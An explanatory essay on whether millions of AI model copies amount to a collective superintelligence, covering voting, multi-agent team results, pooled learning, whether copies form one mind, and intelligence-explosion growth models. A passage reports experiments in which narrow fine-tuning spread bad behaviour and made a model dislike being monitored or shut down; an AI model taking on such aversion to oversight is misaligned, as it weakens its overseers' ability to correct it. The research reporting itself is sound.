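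A vote also works only if the right answer is the most common one. Lean can pick out one correct proof among 100 failures, but the copy that wrote it would lose a vote. If each copy has only a 40 per cent chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, a majority of 101 independent copies is right about 2 per cent of the time. With enough votes, the group gives the answer the model gives most often. This removes occasional slips, such as a dropped minus sign, but not misconceptions.

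Giving the copies different instructions, documents or tools may make their errors less alike. If that lowered ρ to 0.05, 100 copies would count as about 17 independent ones. Letting them talk before they vote could make their errors more alike, since copies that would otherwise have disagreed may adopt a confident early answer. Understanding AI's article *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* mentions groupthink as one risk of large groups of cooperating agents.

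Voting works best on short, self-contained questions. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, cite earlier work in which five agents together scored 89 per cent on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs. They argue that voting helps less when agents have to act over many steps, because an early mistake affects every later step. The agents' views of the world also diverge. In one result the paper cites, these views overlapped by only 34 per cent after ten interactions.

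### Dividing the work

Copies can also do different parts of a job. If a fraction f of the work can go to n copies at once and the rest has to happen in order, the job speeds up by a factor of

**1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)**

Under Amdahl's law, the part of a job that must be done in sequence limits how much extra copies can speed it up. Suppose a job takes one copy 100 hours, and 90 of those hours can be split evenly among copies. Ten copies finish it in 19 hours, and 1,000 copies finish it in about 10 hours and 5 minutes, about 9.9 times as fast as one. A million copies save only another five minutes, because the ten hours of sequential work remain.

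A single copy running ten times as fast would also finish in ten hours, so in this case a tenfold increase in speed helps slightly more than a thousandfold increase in numbers. In *Superintelligence 5*, Katja Grace gave three differences between adding members and adding speed. Extra members help only if the task splits into parts they can work on at the same time, they generally have to spend more effort communicating, and they can't finish any single unit of work as quickly as one sped-up member. She concluded that a comparable fast system could do anything a collective can, at least as well.

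Her example is finding a fact on the internet. Someone who works ten times as fast finds it in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching at once may be only a bit faster than one, depending on how much their times vary. At one extreme, everybody needs exactly an hour, and ten people save no time. At the other, finding the fact is a matter of luck, with the same chance of success every minute, and ten people searching independently find it in a tenth of the time on average. Copies do so well in this second case because it is the same as making repeated attempts with a small p.

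Grace considered one possible exception, that groups often contain people with varied knowledge and approaches. She replied that a single fast system could use varied approaches at different times. This seems right in principle, but it assumes a fast system comparable to the group, and an AI developer may not be able to get one. Nobody can buy a copy that runs a million times as fast as today's, whereas running a million copies mostly takes money and chips.

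Amdahl's law also leaves out communication overhead. Ten copies form 45 pairs that might need to communicate, and 1,000 copies form almost 500,000. Fred Brooks made this problem famous in software engineering with *The Mythical Man-Month*, where he argued that adding people to a late project makes it later. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) looks for the same effect in teams of AI agents that build applications. As teams grew to about eight agents, each agent used fewer tokens. In larger teams, the number of tokens per agent rose again and the total kept climbing. These figures measure only token use, so larger teams might still finish sooner or build better applications.

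### When more agents do worse

Kim and colleagues compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In an "independent" team, the agents work alone and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them. A "centralised" team has a coordinator that assigns and checks the work, a "decentralised" team debates until it agrees, and a "hybrid" team has a coordinator but also lets members talk to each other. This gave 260 combinations of model, organisation and task set. The table shows changes relative to the single agent's average score.

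| Task | One agent's score | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

Across all the tasks and types of team, the average change was −0.3 per cent, but some gains and losses were very large. The financial tasks divide easily. One agent can look into news and regulation, another can read company filings and a third can assess a firm's operations. The coordinator then combines their findings. A single agent going through the same sources in turn ran out of steps before it had examined any of them in enough depth.

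Extra agents did not, however, help to craft a diorite wall in Minecraft. A single agent did it in three actions: it looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and a third to craft the wall. Only the third agent did anything useful, and the team put effort into messages that could have gone into planning.

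Kim and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time. Their results fit this only loosely. Single agents scored 62.9 per cent on office tasks, but decentralised teams did slightly better. On command-line tasks single agents scored 34.4 per cent, well below the threshold, but centralised teams did much worse. Whether a task can be divided seems to be a better guide than how hard it is. The full statistical model, which includes other features of the task and team, did better than the rule of thumb, correctly predicting the best form of organisation in 87 per cent of the cases held back for testing.

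Kim and colleagues tested how best to divide a fixed number of reasoning rounds among copies, which is a narrower question than whether extra copies help. No team had more than four agents, and each team got the same total number of rounds as a single agent, so each member got fewer. With more computing power, every copy could have as many rounds as the single agent had. A team that can pick out good work should then never do worse than one agent, because it can let one member do the task alone and ignore the others. The losses in Minecraft show how badly a team can use a limited number of rounds, but they don't show that adding copies is harmful in itself.

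### Better organisation without a better model

Better organisation was one of Bostrom's three ways to make a group more intelligent. In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) built a group of agents whose organisation could improve. All the agents ran on the same model, whose weights stayed fixed, and differed in their instructions and in what they were allowed to do.

The agents worked in a small market. At each step, those whose instructions matched the situation bid for the right to act. The winner paid its bid to the agent that had acted before it and collected any reward from the task. An agent could therefore make money by leaving the problem in a state that another agent would pay to take over. All the agents paid rent. New agents with revised instructions replaced any that went bankrupt, and rich agents produced slightly altered versions of themselves.

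On the MATH set of mathematics problems, a group of agents based on the small model Llama 3.1 8B started at 15.9 per cent and reached 57.0 per cent in its best run. Each agent could write only about 128 tokens at a time. A single unrestricted agent using the same model scored 51.9 per cent, which is below the group's best run but well above its average of 43.9 per cent. Reporting the best run amounts to making many attempts and using the test's answer key to choose among them.

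The group did better on a financial research test, averaging 52.5 per cent against 45.0 for a single agent. But it did worse than the single agent when Qi and colleagues removed parts of the market. Its average fell to 26.0 per cent when they stopped replacing failed agents with revised ones, and to 33.5 when they stopped successful agents from reproducing. The gain therefore came from how the market organised the agents and from the lessons their instructions accumulated during training, not from the number of copies.

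In September 2026, OpenAI announced that a much larger group, of 10,000 agents, had solved a famous mathematics problem in a few days, according to Understanding AI. If this took three days and the work divided perfectly, a single agent would have needed about 82 years. The article compares such swarms to the reasoning models of 2024, which turned extra computation into better answers by thinking for longer. Splitting the work among hundreds or thousands of agents may do the same, "at least up to a point". A group may also be able to consider more text at once than one copy can, but no member sees all of it, and the agents have to summarise their findings for each other.

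The futurist Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, he argues that extra agents mainly add speed, and that their benefit on harder problems shrinks very quickly and may stop altogether. He expects even billions of copies of today's models to struggle to make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems unless someone finds a much better way to divide those problems up. He concedes there is less experimental data than he would like.

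The result from the 10,000 agents doesn't settle this disagreement. If one agent working for 82 years with good notes would have found the same proof, running 10,000 added only speed, as Naam would expect. But a single agent might have spent those years on one bad idea, while 10,000 can pursue many ideas at once and drop the ones that fail. To find out, somebody would have to run one, 100 and 10,000 agents on the same problems, giving each group the same total computation.

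The model had changed too. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said the company now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, gives them tools to message each other, and encourages them to pursue goals together. He said this training is very difficult. A swarm from 2026 may therefore beat a team from 2025 because its members' weights have changed as they learned to cooperate. The newest models that Kim and colleagues tested were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current teams may lose less to poor coordination than theirs did. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, the writer of One Useful Thing, who teaches managers, says he had expected people to have to design these teams carefully, as they would a company, but now thinks AI can also learn to organise work.

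### Many copies behind one answer

A company can run several copies of a model on each question, pick or combine their answers, and show the customer only the result, so the product looks like one smarter model. xAI's Grok 4 Heavy and Google's Gemini Deep Think, both from 2025, are early examples of products that use parallel thinking.

Extra copies can add a lot. If each copy has an independent 30 per cent chance of solving a problem and the company can recognise a correct solution, eight copies solve it 94 per cent of the time. The customer waits no longer than before if the copies run at the same time, but the computation costs about eight times as much.

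Extra copies also help with tasks that have better and worse answers. Suppose a model's reports average 60 points out of 100, with a standard deviation of 10 points and scores that follow a bell curve. If each copy writes one report and a reliable judge always picks the best, the chosen report scores about 75 points on average with ten copies, 85 with 100 and 92 with 1,000. Each tenfold increase in cost adds fewer points than the last, and an unreliable judge would lower all of these scores.

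Customers who only want good reports have little reason to care how the company produces them, but the method matters more to someone who wants to know whether the underlying model has improved. A product that runs many copies in parallel may beat a rival's single copy while using a weaker model. A fixed budget per problem, like the $300 in the Erdős test, makes the comparison fairer, but the developer can still spend the money on more copies, longer thinking or a larger model. A tester who wants to measure the ability of each copy has to control how many are working.

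Even then, more copies and a better model can have almost exactly the same effect. When p is small, the chance of success depends almost entirely on k multiplied by p. It is 87 per cent with 200 copies and p = 0.01, and also with 100 copies of an improved model for which p = 0.02. On hard problems with checkable answers, doubling the number of copies is therefore about as good as doubling each copy's chance of success. But extra copies are no substitute for a better model when the old model has practically no chance. If a new model had even a 1 per cent chance on an Erdős problem like that, 100 copies of it would probably solve the problem, while a million copies of the old one would still fail.

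## Do copies that pool what they learn remain separate systems?

Most of the copies described so far kept the weights they started with and learned nothing that outlasted the task. But a million copies produce a million records of what succeeded and failed, far more experience than one copy could gather. If the copies can use each other's records, each may get better at the work. It may also become harder to tell whether they are separate systems, because a group whose members all know the same things starts to look like one system running in many places.

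How far either change goes depends on what the copies share. The table lists five degrees of sharing. "Context" means the text a copy has in front of it, including its instructions, any notes and its own work so far.

| Degree of sharing | What passes between copies | Hardware it needs | Does per-copy ability rise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contact | Nothing | Any computer that can run the model | No |
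| Messages and common files | Text, code, data | An ordinary network | Only while the copy has useful material to read |
| Common memory | Selected notes that go into every copy's context | Shared storage, and room in each context | Yes with the notes, no without them |
| Training on pooled records | Records of past work, then a new set of weights | Storage, plus computers for training | Yes, if the training works |
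| Averaged weight updates | A change to every weight, many times over | Computers for training, usually with very fast links | Yes, if the training works |

Copies with no contact start with the same knowledge and skills from training, but they can't share what they learn afterwards. If one copy discovers at noon that a supplier has raised its prices, another copy that needs the price at one o'clock has to find out for itself.

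### Messages, files and common notes

Sharing text saves repeated work. Suppose a copy uses 50,000 tokens to work out how an undocumented program behaves, then writes a 500-token note. If 1,000 copies need this information, they would use 50 million tokens working it out separately, but only about 550,000 if the other 999 read the note. Genewein and colleagues say that any reusable output, from a proof to a scratchpad entry, can help AI systems improve. They call useful material in the context "a very potent way" to raise a model's abilities.

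Adding copies to a group increases the amount they write without increasing how much each copy can read. If each of 1,000 copies writes one 500-token note a day, they produce 500,000 tokens daily. A copy with a 200,000-token context can't read all of a day's notes at once, so someone has to choose which ones it sees.

A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* thought that something similar had happened to human science. A researcher can read only so many papers a year, so as a field grows, each researcher reads a smaller share of it, and most of the field's attention goes to a few papers. The commenter concluded that science would gain much more from better organisation than from extra scientists. Others replied that earlier generations had already made the easy discoveries, and one of them knew of no evidence that would clearly distinguish between the explanations.

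When copies share a memory, software selects notes relevant to the task and puts them into each copy's context. Whether this raises each copy's ability depends on whether the notes count as part of the copy. The notes can let a copy finish tasks on which it would otherwise fail or run out of time, but the copy returns to its original ability once they are removed. The agents in Qi and colleagues' market improved in this way, since their weights stayed fixed while lessons accumulated in their instructions.

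Text also leaves a lot out. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagined AI workers that pass their internal representations directly to one another, with "approximately no miscommunication, ever again". Copies of one model are well suited to this because the same pattern of numbers has the same effect in each. Patel was only 25 per cent sure that his picture of such firms was roughly right. He also thought that words, or something like them, might still be useful, because having to squeeze a thought into a few tokens may turn it into an insight.

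Genewein and colleagues report a related argument by Neil Lawrence. Humans can take in and give out so little information that they have to build rich internal models of the world and of each other. A machine that can exchange much more information may never need such abstractions, and so may never form them. If he is right, copies that exchange everything could end up better informed than copies that exchange only notes, but worse at working out what matters.

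### Learning from the records

Developers can also use the copies' records to train the model further. They collect the work, keep the parts that seem worth learning from, adjust the weights and distribute the new version. Each copy, including any started later, then has the lessons even when its context is empty, so individual copies are more capable without relying on notes.

Today's copies mostly don't learn like this while they work. Genewein and colleagues say the current approach produces models with frozen weights, and they list continual learning among the ingredients researchers are still trying to add. One difficulty is "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model loses old skills as it learns new ones. Until someone solves this, a lesson from one copy's work can reach the weights of the others only when a developer next trains the model.

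Records can also mislead. Genewein and colleagues note that watching what another agent did may not be enough to learn how to decide. Suppose a copy in a hospital recommends surgery after seeing a scan, and the record includes the recommendation but not the scan. A model trained on the record would learn to recommend surgery without the evidence that justified it. Starting with the same weights as the first copy wouldn't help, because the weights don't contain the scan.

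Training may spread behaviour as well as skills. In *Where is the Mind?* (2026), the philosophers Pierre Beckmann and Patrick Butlin review experiments in which training a model on a narrow task changed its behaviour far beyond that task. Models trained to write insecure code also behaved badly in unrelated conversations. Training on bad medical advice and training on extreme sports caused closely related internal changes in models, although the subjects have little in common. In another experiment, training a model on 600 short question-and-answer pairs in which it claimed to be conscious also made it dislike being monitored or shut down.

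None of these experiments involved copies pooling their work, but they suggest that a developer who trains on pooled records could pass on more than the intended skill, and that every copy with the new weights would have the new behavior, even if its own records weren't used.

Text can also change how a copy behaves. Beckmann and Butlin cite studies in which carefully built conversations pushed a model into broadly bad behaviour without any training, and it was then difficult to steer back. A message from another copy could in principle do the same. But ordinary messages between cooperating copies influence behaviour much less than conversations designed to change it, and text affects only the copies that read it, while a change to the weights affects every copy.

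### Hinton's argument

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, argued that copying gives digital minds an enormous advantage in learning. Brains differ slightly, so a pattern of connections that works in one would be useless in another. People therefore have to learn by imitating a teacher, which he called "slow and painful". Digital computers can run the same model on many machines. Thousands of copies can each study a different dataset and work out how their weights should change. The copies then average these changes, so every copy benefits from all the datasets. In Hinton's view, this is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

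The mathematics is simple. Suppose N copies start with the same weights and each looks at b examples. For every example, a copy calculates a gradient, a list of numbers showing how the error would change if each weight increased slightly. The copy averages its b gradients, giving a result g, and all the copies then average their results:

**average gradient = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N**

Each g is a sum over b examples divided by b, so the whole expression is a sum over N × b examples divided by N × b. A single learner that processed all N × b examples would get the same average and make the same change to its weights. Suppose one copy's two examples give gradients of 4 and 0 for some weight, and another's give 6 and 2. The copies' averages are 2 and 4, and the average of those is 3. A single learner with all four examples gets (4 + 0 + 6 + 2) / 4, which is also 3.

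We therefore cannot tell from the result whether many copies learned together or one learner used a larger batch (the set of examples behind each update). Developers routinely split a batch across many chips and combine the gradients, which people usually describe as training one model. Hinton described the same procedure as thousands of agents sharing what they know. Both descriptions are accurate, and they do not differ about what happens in the computers.

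In CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton says that copies of a model with a trillion connections share something like a trillion bits each time they exchange what they have learned. A 1,000-token message carries at most about 17,000 bits if the model chooses each token from 100,000 possibilities, so a trillion bits would fill about 60 million such messages.

This comparison exaggerates how much the copies learn from each other. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, explain that an update from a very small batch is mostly noise, because a few examples are a poor guide to what would help in general. A copy can therefore send a trillion bits and teach another copy less than it would with a well-chosen sentence that saves a week's work.

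### Averaging over a slow network

Copies that average their updates also need much faster connections than copies that send messages. If a model has a trillion weights and the change to each takes 16 bits, one full set of changes is 16 trillion bits. Sending it takes 40 seconds over a 400-gigabit-per-second link, of the kind found in large data centres, and nearly four and a half hours over a fast home connection of one gigabit per second. For a training run of 100,000 updates, the exchanges alone would take about 46 days over the data-centre link and 51 years over the home connection. Engineers can compress the changes or send them while the chips are calculating, but the gap between the two connections is large.

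Copies can also exchange gradients less often. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, trained a model with a billion weights using small batches at first and larger ones later. The model reached a slightly better result than the original training run with 43 per cent fewer updates. Since copies exchange gradients once per update, copies trained this way would make 43 per cent fewer exchanges.

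A more drastic way to cut this time is to let each copy make many updates by itself before averaging the weights. With one exchange for every thousand updates, the 51 years become less than three weeks. But the copies no longer compute their gradients from the same weights, so the result no longer equals that of one learner with a larger batch. The averaged model can also work worse than any of the copies did before averaging. Suppose a weight works equally well at +1 and −1 but badly at 0. If one copy moves to +1 and the other to −1, their average is 0. Real models have billions of weights that depend on each other, and copies can avoid this problem only if their weights don't drift too far apart between exchanges.

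### How many copies can usefully learn together?

Even on a perfect network, extra copies eventually stop making learning much faster. McCandlish and colleagues explained why. A gradient from a few examples is unreliable, and averaging over more of them makes it more accurate, so the learner can safely take a larger step. Once the average is nearly exact, more examples barely change it. If B is the number of examples per update, their analysis implies that the number of steps needed to reach a given level of performance is

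**steps = minimum steps × (1 + B_noise / B)**

The minimum number of steps is the number that a learner with a perfectly accurate gradient would need. The noise scale, B_noise, measures how much the gradients of single examples vary relative to the size of their average. If the gradients are nearly the same, B_noise is small and a few examples are enough to estimate the average well. The critical batch size is the batch size beyond which more examples speed up training only a little, and McCandlish and colleagues predicted that it would be about equal to B_noise.

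The total number of examples follows a matching formula, minimum examples × (1 + B / B_noise). Suppose B_noise is 1,000 and each copy supplies 10 examples per update.

| Copies | Examples per update | Steps, relative to the minimum | Total examples, relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 101 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 100 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 2 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 1.1 | 11 |

Ten copies learn about nine times as fast as one and process hardly any more examples in total. But 1,000 copies learn less than twice as fast as 100 and process more than five times as many examples in total.

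The formula for step size implies that each copy's influence shrinks as more copies contribute. The best step is about 9 per cent of the largest useful one with 10 copies, and about 91 per cent with 1,000. The step is ten times larger, but a hundred times as many copies contribute to it, so each has a tenth of its former influence. Copies mostly add to each other's lessons until their number reaches around the critical batch size, after which they mostly repeat them.

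The critical batch size varies widely. McCandlish and colleagues found limits from tens of thousands of examples for an image recognition task to millions for AI players of the video game Dota 2. Their method of estimating it, the noise scale, seems to be unreliable for language models. Merrill and colleagues measured the critical batch size more directly, by continuing to train partly trained models with one billion and seven billion weights on batches of different sizes. They found that the noise scale was too low by several orders of magnitude. For both models, the measured value started near zero, rose quickly as training progressed and levelled off at about 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or nearly 17 million tokens.

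Others have found that the critical batch size depends mainly on how much data the model trains on. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a formula from earlier experiments, in which the critical batch size is 22.91 × D^0.47 tokens and D is the total number of training tokens. This gives about 390,000 tokens for a run of one billion tokens and about four million for a run of 152 billion. Under the formula, ten times as much data supports a batch only about three times as large. The formula is approximate, however. It gives about 1.2 million tokens for a run of 10.4 billion, but *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports almost no loss of performance in a run of that length with batches of two million.

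If every copy supplied one 4,096-token document per update, about 4,000 copies would fill the largest useful batch that Merrill and colleagues measured. In a population of a million, the other 996,000 would make learning only slightly faster. This applies to models learning to predict text, but copies learning from their own actions may benefit from a larger group, since McCandlish and colleagues expected more noise when an agent must work out which of its many actions led to success. The Dota system ran tens of thousands of games in parallel and learned from more than a million moments of play at a time.

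The limit also applies only to how quickly a group learns, not to how much there is to learn. The formula assumes that all copies draw their examples from the same source. If 1,000 copies each work in a different trade, a copy that stays in its own trade may never see what the others see, however long it trains. Pooling would then give every copy skills it couldn't have learned alone. Hinton's argument is strongest in this case, because his copies have different datasets.

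### When does a group become one mind?

Bostrom suggested that a group could become a single mind if it were integrated tightly enough. If so, the difference between one mind and many is a matter of degree, but this does not settle what integration consists of.

Biology has examples of separate living things combining into a new individual. Noema's *Are We Accidentally Building A Planetary Brain?* describes these "major transitions" in evolution, which the biologists Eörs Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith studied. When single cells became animals, for example, they gave up some of their autonomy. A skin cell can't live by itself as its distant ancestors did.

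Unlike cells, copies that average their updates become more alike without coming to depend on each other. Each copy gains everything the group has learned, so it can work alone better than before. It keeps its skills if it is isolated, and if it is deleted, the group loses only the work in that copy's context.

Dividing up a job can make copies depend on each other even if they never exchange weights. For example, a thousand copies working on different parts of a program may need each other to finish it. Knowing the same things and functioning as parts of a whole are therefore separate properties, and a group can have either without the other.

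The second property doesn't require much sharing of knowledge. Drawing on the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, Genewein and colleagues suggest that AI agents could form "group agents", such as fully automated companies, whose beliefs and aims differ from those of their members. A standard voting puzzle shows how. Suppose three copies must decide whether to buy a business, and should buy only if the price is fair and the seller is honest. The copies have read different documents. The first accepts both claims, the second accepts only that the price is fair, and the third accepts only that the seller is honest. If they vote on each claim separately, both pass by two votes to one, so the group buys, although only the first copy would have done so alone. If the copies had pooled their documents and all reached the same view, the group's view would have matched theirs.

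Genewein and colleagues reserve the term "superintelligence" for a system that outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually everything. They say they set the bar this high to avoid "precisely distinguishing between individuals and collectives". At a minimum, the system should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. That amounts to at least 100,000 years of expert work in one year. The experts may use only the technology of 2010, so they can't build a superintelligence to solve the problem for them. In Bostrom's terms, the test compares direct reach and excludes indirect reach.

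By this definition, a single superintelligence may consist of millions of copies. Its performance alone doesn't show whether the copies are brilliant or just very numerous, and the same is true of a product that runs many copies to produce one answer. Genewein and colleagues think it would be hard to deny that a billion fast human-level systems had reached superintelligence, whereas in 1998 Bostrom would have asked whether they formed an intellect.

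### Are copies separate because their contexts differ?

One might argue that copies remain separate as long as each has its own context. One copy may be reading a contract while another repairs a program, and what each thinks depends on what it has read. On this view, they are like people who had the same education and then took different jobs.

The context is at least a better basis for counting than the hardware. Beckmann and Butlin repeat an example from Chalmers in which computers in New York, Texas and California handle successive steps of one conversation. A single chip can also work on several conversations at once. Beckmann and Butlin therefore take seriously the "virtual instance" view, on which each mind in an AI system, if there are any, is the model as it runs in one conversation, wherever the calculations happen.

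They also describe how the steps of a conversation are connected. As a language model processes each token, it stores numbers that later steps can look up. In Llama 3 70B, which they say is at least 20 times smaller than the leading systems, the step after 100 tokens draws on 64,000 links to earlier steps, each carrying 128 numbers. In ordinary use, these links don't run from one conversation to another.

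Beckmann and Butlin tested how much the stored numbers matter. They used a conversation in which the model Qwen 3 32B had drifted into a character called Aura. When they asked "who are you?" ten times, it called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time. They then altered some of the stored numbers by about 15 per cent without changing the text of the conversation, and it called itself a "language model" all ten times. The experiment is small and they call the results preliminary, but it supports the idea that a copy's behaviour depends on a history that other copies don't have.

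A copy can easily acquire another's history by processing the same transcript. The numbers a model stores as it reads normally follow from the text and the weights, so the second copy will rebuild practically the same numbers. For 10,000 tokens, Llama 3 70B stores about 3.3 gigabytes, but only the text, about 40 kilobytes, needs to be sent. It would therefore be strange to count copies as separate because their contexts differ, since two copies would become one when they received the same transcript and two again as soon as they read different words.

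A stricter view avoids this result. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) examines several ways a model could describe what it is, including as a single running process. On that view, two processes with exactly the same context are different individuals, so copies remain separate whatever they share. But the view separates them by counting processes, so the differences between their contexts no longer matter.

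*This Is So Claude!* (2026) explains that, on the virtual instance view, a change of model ends the instance even if the user's conversation continues. If every small update counted as a change of model, copies that averaged their weights once a minute would all be replaced by new instances every minute. Sharing what they learned more often would make each instance even shorter. Beckmann and Butlin's example is a chatbot that switches between a standard model and a reasoning model, so the view may not be meant to cover tiny, frequent updates.

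Beckmann and Butlin also consider the "model-persona" view, on which a mind is the set of mechanisms in a model that produce one stable character, such as the helpful assistant. There would then be far fewer minds, because every conversation with that character would involve the same mind, even across a million copies of the assistant. They don't choose between this view and the others, and their evidence doesn't seem to require a choice.

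Because copies have different contexts, one can know things that another doesn't, so they can act at cross purposes. But they don't necessarily learn separately, since what each finds out may later be added to every copy's weights through training. How separate they are depends partly on how long this takes.

Human organisations have a similar delay. In *Superintelligence 5*, Katja Grace observed that they tend to be slow compared with their members. If someone steals chewing gum from a Target shop, an employee can react at once, but Target as an organisation made its decisions about staffing and procedures months earlier. Copies that pool their updates every night would be much quicker, though each would still spend the day acting on things that only it had seen. The shorter the interval between updates, the less any copy knows that the others don't, and the better the case for calling them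 one system. For the trillion-weight model on a home connection, a full exchange takes nearly four and a half hours. In that time, a copy running at 100 tokens a second can write 1.6 million tokens that have had no effect on the others.

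## How can more copies lead to better models?

Bostrom claims that each form of superintelligence could eventually produce the other two, and for some pairs this is easy to accept. A very fast or very clever AI could become a collective by acquiring more computers and copying itself, and a clever one could probably design faster chips. It is harder to see how a large number of copies of one model could produce a model that thinks better than any of them. To do so, they would have to work as AI researchers.

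Human researchers have built chess programs that no human can beat, though their brains are no better than their grandparents' were. So a group can build something that outperforms all its members, at least in one field. It is less clear whether AI copies could do this without people, what they would need besides large numbers, and how long it would take.

### A workforce of copies

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many AI researchers one company could run. OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. In one test of AI research skills, models wrote about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. At that rate, 10¹³ tokens would cover some 20 million working days of research every day. Allowing for a tenfold error either way, this would be equivalent to a workforce of 2 million to 200 million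 people, whereas the leading companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that a model as good as an expert researcher would need no more computing power to run than today's models, and that OpenAI would leave no chips for its customers.

To work out how much faster such a workforce would make progress, economists use an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 for technology in general. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how others have applied it to AI:

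**g = θ · L^λ · A^(−β)**

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| g | The growth rate of A, for example 50 per cent a year |
| A | The state of AI software; it doubles when the same result takes half as much computation |
| L | Research labour, which can be human or AI |
| λ (lambda) | How much extra researchers help; a value below 1 means that people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work |
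| β (beta) | How fast ideas get harder to find |
| θ (theta) | A constant that sets the overall pace |

If λ = 0.5, 100 times as many copies make progress 100^0.5 = 10 times faster at first. Progress slows as the copies use up the easier ideas. If β = 1, growth is back to its original rate once the software is ten times better. At that software level, the original number of copies would make progress at only a tenth of that rate.

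Nobody knows λ for AI researchers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that it may be closer to 1 for them than for humans. When a field takes on more people, the newcomers may be less able than those already there, whereas every copy is equally able. But copies that share blind spots may think of the same experiments. A shared list of what each copy is trying would prevent some of this duplication, but it wouldn't give the copies a wider range of ideas.

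### When better software means more copies

More efficient software lets the same chips run more copies. If software that is twice as good allows twice as many, then L = cA, where c depends on the chips, and the equation becomes

**g = θ · c^λ · A^(λ−β)**

Growth now speeds up as the software improves only if λ is greater than β, meaning that the benefit of the extra copies outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The table shows what happens under three pairs of values for λ and β if the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months, the starting point that Chan and colleagues use.

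| λ | β | Second doubling | Nine doublings in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 6.4 months | About 20 years |
| 1 | 1 | 4.5 months | About 3.4 years |
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 3.4 months | About 1.4 years |

Nine doublings make the software 512 times better. With λ = 0.5, the copies still reach that level, but each doubling takes them longer than the last. Bostrom's claim was only about what each form could eventually produce, so it doesn't require progress to accelerate. The values of λ and β matter much more for predicting whether this would take a year or a century.

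Chan and colleagues get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01 by averaging earlier estimates for three areas of AI research. They calculate that progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half if AI did all the research and nothing else held it back. But a λ of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas economists normally assume that λ is at most 1. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, progress would slow down very slightly instead. We can't just lower λ and keep β the same, though, because the data are more informative about their ratio than about either value alone. That ratio is also very uncertain. For two of the three areas, its range of plausible values extends well below 1, where progress slows down instead of speeding up.

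The estimates also measure research labour by counting published authors. They come from years when computing power also grew quickly, so some of the progress they attribute to researchers may have come from more chips.

Even if λ is greater than β, the equation doesn't show that copies can create a better mind. Ord points out that A measures efficiency in models of this kind, so the models describe a "labour explosion", in which the number of equally able workers grows, rather than an intelligence explosion. In Bostrom's terms, the collective gets larger. Ord treats this as a lower bound, since the copies could also work on making AI more intelligent. Chan and colleagues also consider that possibility, but they have to convert greater ability into an equivalent number of researchers, using an assumption they call potentially questionable.

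Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give figures that imply a rough exchange rate between a model's ability and the number of copies. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. One extra point on the index would be worth about as much to a research team as 16 to 35 per cent more copies. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so one copy of the newer model would be worth between 11 and 120 copies of the older one. Cunningham and colleagues warn that the underlying estimates are out of date and come from two separate studies of different tasks. Using a fixed exchange rate also means assuming that enough copies can make up for any lack of ability.

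### Tasks that no copy can do

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, rejects the assumption that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. If they could, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and it does seem unlikely that any number of students would have come up with GPT if none of them had the right idea.

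Tadepalli's alternative divides research into many tasks, such as choosing a question, writing code and interpreting results, and assumes that extra work on one task is a poor substitute for work on another. AI can do a share α of them and humans do the rest. Even with unlimited copies, research output can't exceed

**output of the human researchers alone × (1 − α)^(−2.56)**

where the exponent comes from an estimate of how far one task can stand in for another. If AI can do half the tasks, unlimited copies raise output about sixfold. If it can do 90 per cent, the limit is about 370 times. The copies complete their share almost instantly, and then everyone waits for the humans.

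If the copies can't do every task and there are no humans to do the rest, the formula gives an output of zero, however many copies there are. This is a much more serious problem for Bostrom's claim than slow progress. A collective can build a better mind only if its members can do everything the work requires, or can get others to do what they can't. Real research probably doesn't fail as completely as the formula implies, because a team that is bad at choosing questions will still sometimes choose a good one.

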